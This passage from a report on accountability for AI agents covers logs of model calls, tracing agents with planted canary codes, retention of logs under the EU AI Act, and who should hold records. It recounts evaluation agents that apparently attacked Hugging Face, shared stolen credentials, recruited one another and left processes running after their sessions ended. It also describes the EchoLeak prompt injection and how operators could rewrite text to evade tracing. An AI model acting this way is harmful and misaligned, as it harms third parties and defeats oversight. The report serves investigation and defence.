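Whether better records of model calls would have shortened all this is a matter of judgement. The agents were part of internal evaluations, not programs in a customer's cloud account, so there was no outside provider's log and no bill to compare it with. The nearest equivalent would be a record made by OpenAI wherever its agents' calls reached its own model servers. Suppose this record had included the full text, time and run identifier of every call, and OpenAI's security staff could search it.

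When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, it could also have searched its own agents' calls from the days of the attack, which might have saved up to three days between 17 and 20 July. Searching for the name of a dataset that the attacker had uploaded could have led to the right runs within minutes. "Hugging Face" would have been a much worse search term, because plenty of ordinary work at an AI company involves the site. But Hugging Face would have had to share the dataset's name, and OpenAI would have needed some reason to suspect its own agents.

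The record would also have saved the researchers work in August. It would have given them a time for every call, so they wouldn't have had to estimate the order of events, and a run identifier, which would have made the runs easier to count. They would still have had to search the text to find out which runs had used the message board.

Attribution doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle on 27 June. OpenAI's staff had already linked the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the evaluation continued. A more precise identifier would have changed that only if it had led someone to take the activity more seriously.

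Run labels would also have left out many of the relationships between the agents. They recruited one another through the message board, so the software would have had no parent to put in a `parent_run` label. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

An agent could also act on something another agent had found. On 10 July, one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. A record of calls could show which run later received one of these sets, but an investigator would have to follow the messages back to find the run that discovered it. Some agents set up software that sent information to the board after their runs had ended, and no model call would have accompanied those messages.

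Hugging Face couldn't have searched any of these records. It had a detailed log of the attack but no way to ask the right company for the matching calls.

### A planted signal

Chocron and colleagues propose a way for a victim to ask where the harm came from. They accept that investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. But they worry that every case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents could cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

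In one method, somebody plants a canary, which is a distinctive signal, in material the agent will read. The agent's software normally passes this material to the model, so the signal should end up in the provider's records next to the operator's account. A watermark is a pattern in the text a model produces. It can help identify the model, but thousands of accounts may use that model.

Suppose one of the storage company's agents starts sending hundreds of refund demands to a supplier's support chat, and the supplier can't tell whose agent it is. The tracing would take four steps:

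1. **Plant the canary.** An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, includes an invented reference code in a reply to the agent, for example `RF-83K2-VLM`.
2. **Ask the providers.** It notes when the agent received the reply, say 14:05, and sends the code and a short period around that time to each participating provider. The period has to allow for queues and inaccurate clocks.
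3. **Search the records.** Each provider looks for the code in the inputs of every session that was active in that period.
4. **Act on the result.** A provider that finds a match identifies the session and account. It can warn the operator, suspend the account or pass the result to the authorised body for further investigation.

If the agent doesn't accept messages, the authorised body has to plant the code somewhere the agent is likely to go next, such as a page on a website it visits regularly. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the code and the search fails without implicating anyone else.

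To find the run, the provider needs the input text of each call, linked to a session and account. Usage totals or a log of token counts would not help. The provider must also receive the search request before it deletes the text.

### How often the provider finds the right session

When the operator isn't trying to hide, a simple code works very well. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had planted in conversations and in the server responses of simulated hacking exercises. The main difficulty is getting the code to the model, because some agents shorten or summarise web pages before the model reads them. When another language model extracted the content of a page, each of the eight best-performing types of visible code still got through more than 60% of the time.

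An operator who wants to avoid detection can remove the code by rewriting everything before it reaches the provider. For this case, the researchers use features of the content's meaning or style, such as an angry customer or a particular page layout. Any one of these is common, so they plant several and look for the combination. In their experiments with conversations, they chose patterns at random from a list of 30 writing patterns and kept the choice secret.

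For each result in the table below, the researchers planted five features. A session counted as a match if the detector found at least the required number of them. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knows the full list of features and tries to replace each one it finds, but doesn't know which five the researchers planted.

| Material | Features required | Found without evasion | Found after general rewriting | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
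|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low error rate can produce many wrong matches. If a provider had 100,000 unrelated conversations active in the search period, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 wrong matches alongside the right one. Although the provider ranks its matches, suspending accounts on this evidence alone would be reckless.

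With nine planted features and six required, the error rate for conversations falls to 0.2%, or about 200 wrong matches among the 100,000. The chance of finding the right conversation also falls, to 79%. The authorised body could instead repeat the original test with a new random choice of features each time. If the results were independent, an unrelated conversation would match three times in a row with probability 0.015³, or an average of about 0.3 wrong matches among the 100,000. The right conversation would match all three times in about 90% of cases (0.964³). Real results would probably be worse, because a conversation that naturally contains many of the features is likely to match again.

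Evasion is harder when the operator doesn't know which patterns were planted. If the researchers plant k patterns and require m of them for a match, the operator has to remove at least k − m + 1 to avoid one. With five planted and three required, the operator has to remove three. An operator who perfectly removed 15 of the 30 patterns on the list would have a 50% chance of removing enough of the planted ones, and would have to remove 28 to be certain. With nine planted and four required, the operator has to remove six, and the chance with 15 removed falls to about 21%.

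Removing so much can damage the agent's work, for example by deleting account numbers that a scam agent needs. In a separate test with nine planted features, targeted rewriting reduced detection in conversations from 100% to 84.7%, but it also made the messages more than twice as long and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers.

An operator could also ignore any conversation that contains suspiciously many of the listed features, but these features are so common that this would exclude 84% of ordinary conversations with nine features planted and six required.

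These results come from experiments on the researchers' own data, not a real provider's logs. A language model wrote the conversations, and the error rate for hacking exercises is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones. This gave the detector more text in which to find the features, which may have made it look more accurate than it is.

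### Where a canary wouldn't help

The method can't trace an agent whose model runs entirely on the operator's own machines. It also needs the right provider to cooperate, and the victim usually doesn't know which provider that is. If no provider finds a match, the victim can't tell whether the model is self-hosted, its provider doesn't participate, the log has expired, or the agent never passed the planted text to the model.

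A match identifies an account, which may belong to a company that resells access to the model or to someone whose key the operator stole. The authorised body would then have to continue the search.

The Hugging Face case would have posed other problems for the method. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider cooperates honestly and the operator doesn't cooperate at all, but OpenAI was both provider and operator. It would have had to search its internal evaluations as well as customers' accounts. Hugging Face might not have needed to plant a canary, since any sufficiently long and unique text that the agents had read could serve as one. But if one agent had posted that text on the message board, the search could also have matched agents that read the post but never accessed Hugging Face.

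The search can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. It takes place inside the provider, so the authorised body doesn't see unrelated conversations. But the provider has to keep its customers' inputs and scan every session in the chosen period, and a wrong match could lead somebody to read a private conversation. An official could also misuse the method to identify an anonymous critic, by sending a message with a planted code and waiting for the critic's AI assistant to read it. Chocron and colleagues therefore want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests, and keep a record of each one for auditors. They also want somebody to review each match before anyone acts on it.

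## Who must keep the logs and who may read them

A provider can search for a canary only while it still has the text of the calls, and nobody can investigate a run whose records have expired. European law will require some companies to keep logs, but only for certain AI systems and mostly not before December 2027. Otherwise, contracts and settings largely determine which records are kept.

### What the EU AI Act requires

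The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as checking creditworthiness or recognizing people's faces from a distance. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Tidying a company's files is on neither list, so the logging duties wouldn't have applied to the run that deleted the lease.

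Suppose the storage company also lets private customers pay in instalments and uses an agent on Bedrock to assess their credit. This agent would probably be high-risk under the Act. The Act defines the "provider" as the company that develops a system and puts it into use under its own name. This report calls that company the "system provider", because "provider" elsewhere means the company serving the model. The "deployer" is whoever uses the system. If the storage company built the credit agent itself, it would be both system provider and deployer, and AWS would ordinarily be neither.

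The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its daily operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the resulting logs.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty | Minimum period | Would a log of model calls be enough? |
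|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | Build a system that can record relevant events | The system's lifetime | Perhaps for credit checks, but not for remote biometric identification |
| 19 | System provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months | Only if the system generates no other logs |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months | Only if the system generates no other logs |
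| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | None stated | No, though it would help |

The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Bedrock's invocation log has no field for the people who verified the result. Mahale points out that the Act sets no minimum content for credit-check logs. The storage company could therefore log every prompt and response, nominally satisfy Article 12, and still have no record of whether an employee overrode the agent's recommendation.

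A technical standard could fill this gap, but the Commission's request for one only asks the standards bodies to cover "all elements referred to in Article 12", so the request adds no detail to the Act about what a company should log. A draft standard on logging, which was out for consultation until 20 August 2026, may supply that detail, but Mahale couldn't read it.

The six-month rule in the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers' logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". That includes the storage company's invocation log, which is in its own AWS account, but not any copy that AWS or Anthropic keeps for its own purposes. Mahale notes that when a system relies on several outside services, nobody has to hold the whole trace.

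AWS suggests keeping records of model calls for 30 to 90 days, which would be too short for the credit agent. A written retention policy may not be enough either. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often can't prove that they cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

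### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force on 27 July. It postpones Articles 12, 19 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Systems already in use on the new date are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. If the storage company launches its credit agent in November 2027, it may never have to keep logs for it. But operators often change an agent's model, instructions and tools, and the Omnibus doesn't specify how much change counts as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

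The right to an explanation may already apply. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives this right to people significantly affected by a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output, if they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The Omnibus doesn't mention this article among its delays, and Mahale concludes that it has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, supports the general point that duties the Omnibus doesn't address keep their old dates.

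A deployer could reasonably object that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, because the Omnibus also delayed the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk. But if Mahale is right, a customer refused credit today can demand an explanation 16 months before anyone has to keep the log that would support it.

Even then, the customer can't use Article 86 to demand the log. They can ask what part the agent played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. That seems to require at least the facts the agent relied on. A log of the agent's prompts could supply those facts, but it often can't show which of them caused the output.

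### Who can demand to see the logs

Article 21 will let national authorities demand a high-risk system's logs from the system provider, but the Omnibus delayed both this power and the duty to keep the logs. Under the amended Article 77, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can ask the market surveillance authority for records it needs. If necessary, that authority can request them from the system provider or the deployer.

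The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also makes the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group. It can demand information and carry out inspections, and a company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but the logs need to be kept for only six months, so they could be gone for the last four and a half years of that period. An investigator may then have no record of what the agent did, only the technical description of how it was supposed to work, which must be kept for ten years.

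A system provider must also investigate after a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Mahale considers this duty to be already in force, but the duty doesn't specify which records the investigation should use.

None of these provisions gives the landlord a right to the storage company's logs. They give access to authorities, and anyone else would have to rely on a court or a contract. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request a copy of their own personal data, which may include passages in a log, but this right would help a customer who was refused credit more than it would help a landlord.

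### Laws on frontier AI in US states

California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models rather than the operators of agents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require an independent audit. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If they redact a published safety document, they must keep the full version for five years.

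New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires a log of every model call. A developer may well need such a log to write an accurate report, but the duty to report disasters gives it little reason to record thousands of ordinary runs, even though a company's lease might go missing in one of them.

### How much of the text to keep

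The records most useful to an investigator are also the most dangerous to hold, because an agent's prompts can include customer files, private emails and passwords that its tools returned. A company can reduce the danger by keeping hashes instead of the text, or by keeping only the usage counts and identities it needs for billing.

| What the company keeps | What an investigator of the lease could establish | What a leak would expose |
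|---|---|---|
| Token counts and caller identity | Which credential called the model, when, and how much text was involved | Who uses agents, and when |
| Hashes as well | Whether a saved copy of a prompt matches what the software sent, and whether two calls share text | Short values that an outsider can guess |
| Full prompts and responses | What the file list contained and what the model asked for | Everything the agents read and wrote |

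A hash of a whole prompt can't be searched for the word "lease", but it can show whether a copy of the prompt produced later is genuine. Hashing each block of text separately also makes it possible to group calls into runs, as researchers did with Alibaba's traffic.

Hashes protect long texts much better than short ones. If the log has a hash of a customer's salary, and an intruder knows the salary is a whole number below 200,000, the intruder can use a laptop to hash every possible salary in about a second and find the match. The company can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash, but then outsiders can't check the hashes without the key.

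Agents make full logs harder to clean up because they resend the conversation with each call. Suppose a tool returns a password after the third of the finance sub-agent's 40 calls. The password appears in the input of calls 4 to 40, so the company has 37 copies to remove. If the company had filtered the tool's result before the fourth call, the logs would contain no copies, but the agent might have needed the password to do its job.

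Storage costs are a weaker argument for keeping less log data. At four characters per token, 1.2 billion tokens a day come to about 4.8 GB of plain text. Six months of that is under 900 GB, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

Article 26 allows data protection law to override the six-month minimum. It seems sensible for the company to keep identities and counts for years, keep full text for a shorter fixed period, and require a second person's approval before anyone reads the text. Otherwise managers could easily use a log meant for holding agents accountable to read what employees type into them.

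### How long providers keep their copies

In 2025, Anthropic deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). It could keep them for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, or when the law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they stored no data by default. Such terms change, so an operator should check its own contract.

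If the landlord asked about the lease after four months, a copy with a 30-day limit would already have been deleted. The storage company could still have its own invocation log, because a zero-retention agreement covers the provider's copy, not the customer's.

The zero-retention agreement matters more to outsiders. In the earlier example of an agent that floods a supplier with refund demands, the operator may be a fraudster who keeps no log or refuses to share it. If the provider keeps no log either, no one can use a planted code to find the run. Ezell and colleagues suggest that restrictive eligibility rules for zero retention could reduce misuse. However, a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want zero retention and is unlikely to be a fraudster.

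They recommend that developers and deployers store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. Agents that make financial decisions, spend money from users' accounts or read material about weapons could have longer periods from the start. This directs the extra storage to the runs most likely to cause harm, but somebody has to predict which runs those are, and a company might well have classed the overnight tidy-up as low-risk.

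### What an investigator would ask for

Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to a chain of causes. Choices in training and design make some failures more likely, circumstances such as a misleading web page set them off, and the agent then makes an observable error, such as overlooking an instruction. A log of model calls is most informative about the last two. The list of records they want is therefore much longer:

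| Type of information | Include in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the surrounding software, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| The system | Exact version, public documentation and settings such as temperature | Change logs, training details and, in severe cases, access to the system itself |
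| Tools | Name, version, possible actions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do, how it gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For the lease, the last row would include a list of the finance folder's contents before and after the run, which no record of model calls can provide. The researchers also want the model's reasoning.

Their main case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after outside researchers reported it. The public notices describe what happened, but they don't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognised it as suspect and obeyed anyway. The email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning could help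 show which it was, and the two problems might need different fixes.

Public incident databases don't have such material because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models came closer in 2025 by asking developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. Ezell and colleagues complained that the EU hadn't explained how to do this analysis or what information to use. The AI Act's logging articles still require much less than their full list. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but not in a rule about logs.

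### Who should hold the trail

Two of the three researchers had already worked on *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which considers agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper also covers how companies that supply computing power or software could help when no single company runs the whole system, and discusses the risks of privacy loss and concentrated power.

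*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules. The proposed records would contain much less than an invocation log. A cloud company can often tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the work uses, without reading the customer's data. The paper cited a US executive order that had begun to require cloud companies to keep records, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

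The argument for having the provider keep the logs of agent runs is that it receives calls from every operator that uses its models, including operators who would rather not keep a log. The provider also has no obvious reason to hide a customer's misconduct, while an operator that controls its own log can delete an embarrassing run.

The most serious objection is surveillance. A provider that keeps every prompt has a searchable archive of its customers' business and, through their agents, of many people who never agreed to be in it. Police, hackers and the provider's own staff may want to look at it. Storing this text for six months is very different from receiving it for a few seconds to run the model, though defenders can reply that the provider receives it either way.

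As a compromise, the provider could keep the time, account and a keyed hash of each call for a long period, while the operator keeps the text. An investigator could then check the operator's copy against the provider's hash. If the operator had deleted the text, the hash would at least show that a call was missing. This arrangement wouldn't help anyone use a planted code to trace an unknown operator.

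Giving the records to providers would also concentrate power. A handful of companies would learn in detail how thousands of others, including some of their competitors, use agents. A provider is also not neutral when its own agents cause the harm, as happened with Hugging Face, and OpenAI kept the right to redact what the outside researchers published. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share what they learn from incidents. An independent auditing service like the one Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would help, but somebody would have to pay for it, and it would become another attractive target for attackers.

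Commercial secrecy is easier to deal with, because investigators can examine sensitive material on the company's premises or through a restricted connection and publish only their findings. Similarly, the Omnibus lets companies under investigation read the AI Office's case files on terms that protect business secrets, but it doesn't extend this right to people those companies may have harmed.

Arrangements with providers don't cover models that operators run themselves. If such an operator rents its machines, the cloud company could confirm that a large model was running at the time, but probably not what it was doing. If the operator owns the machines, no cloud company has even that record. The supplier whose website the agent flooded would then have to rely on its own server log, which may be the only record of the run that the operator can't delete.
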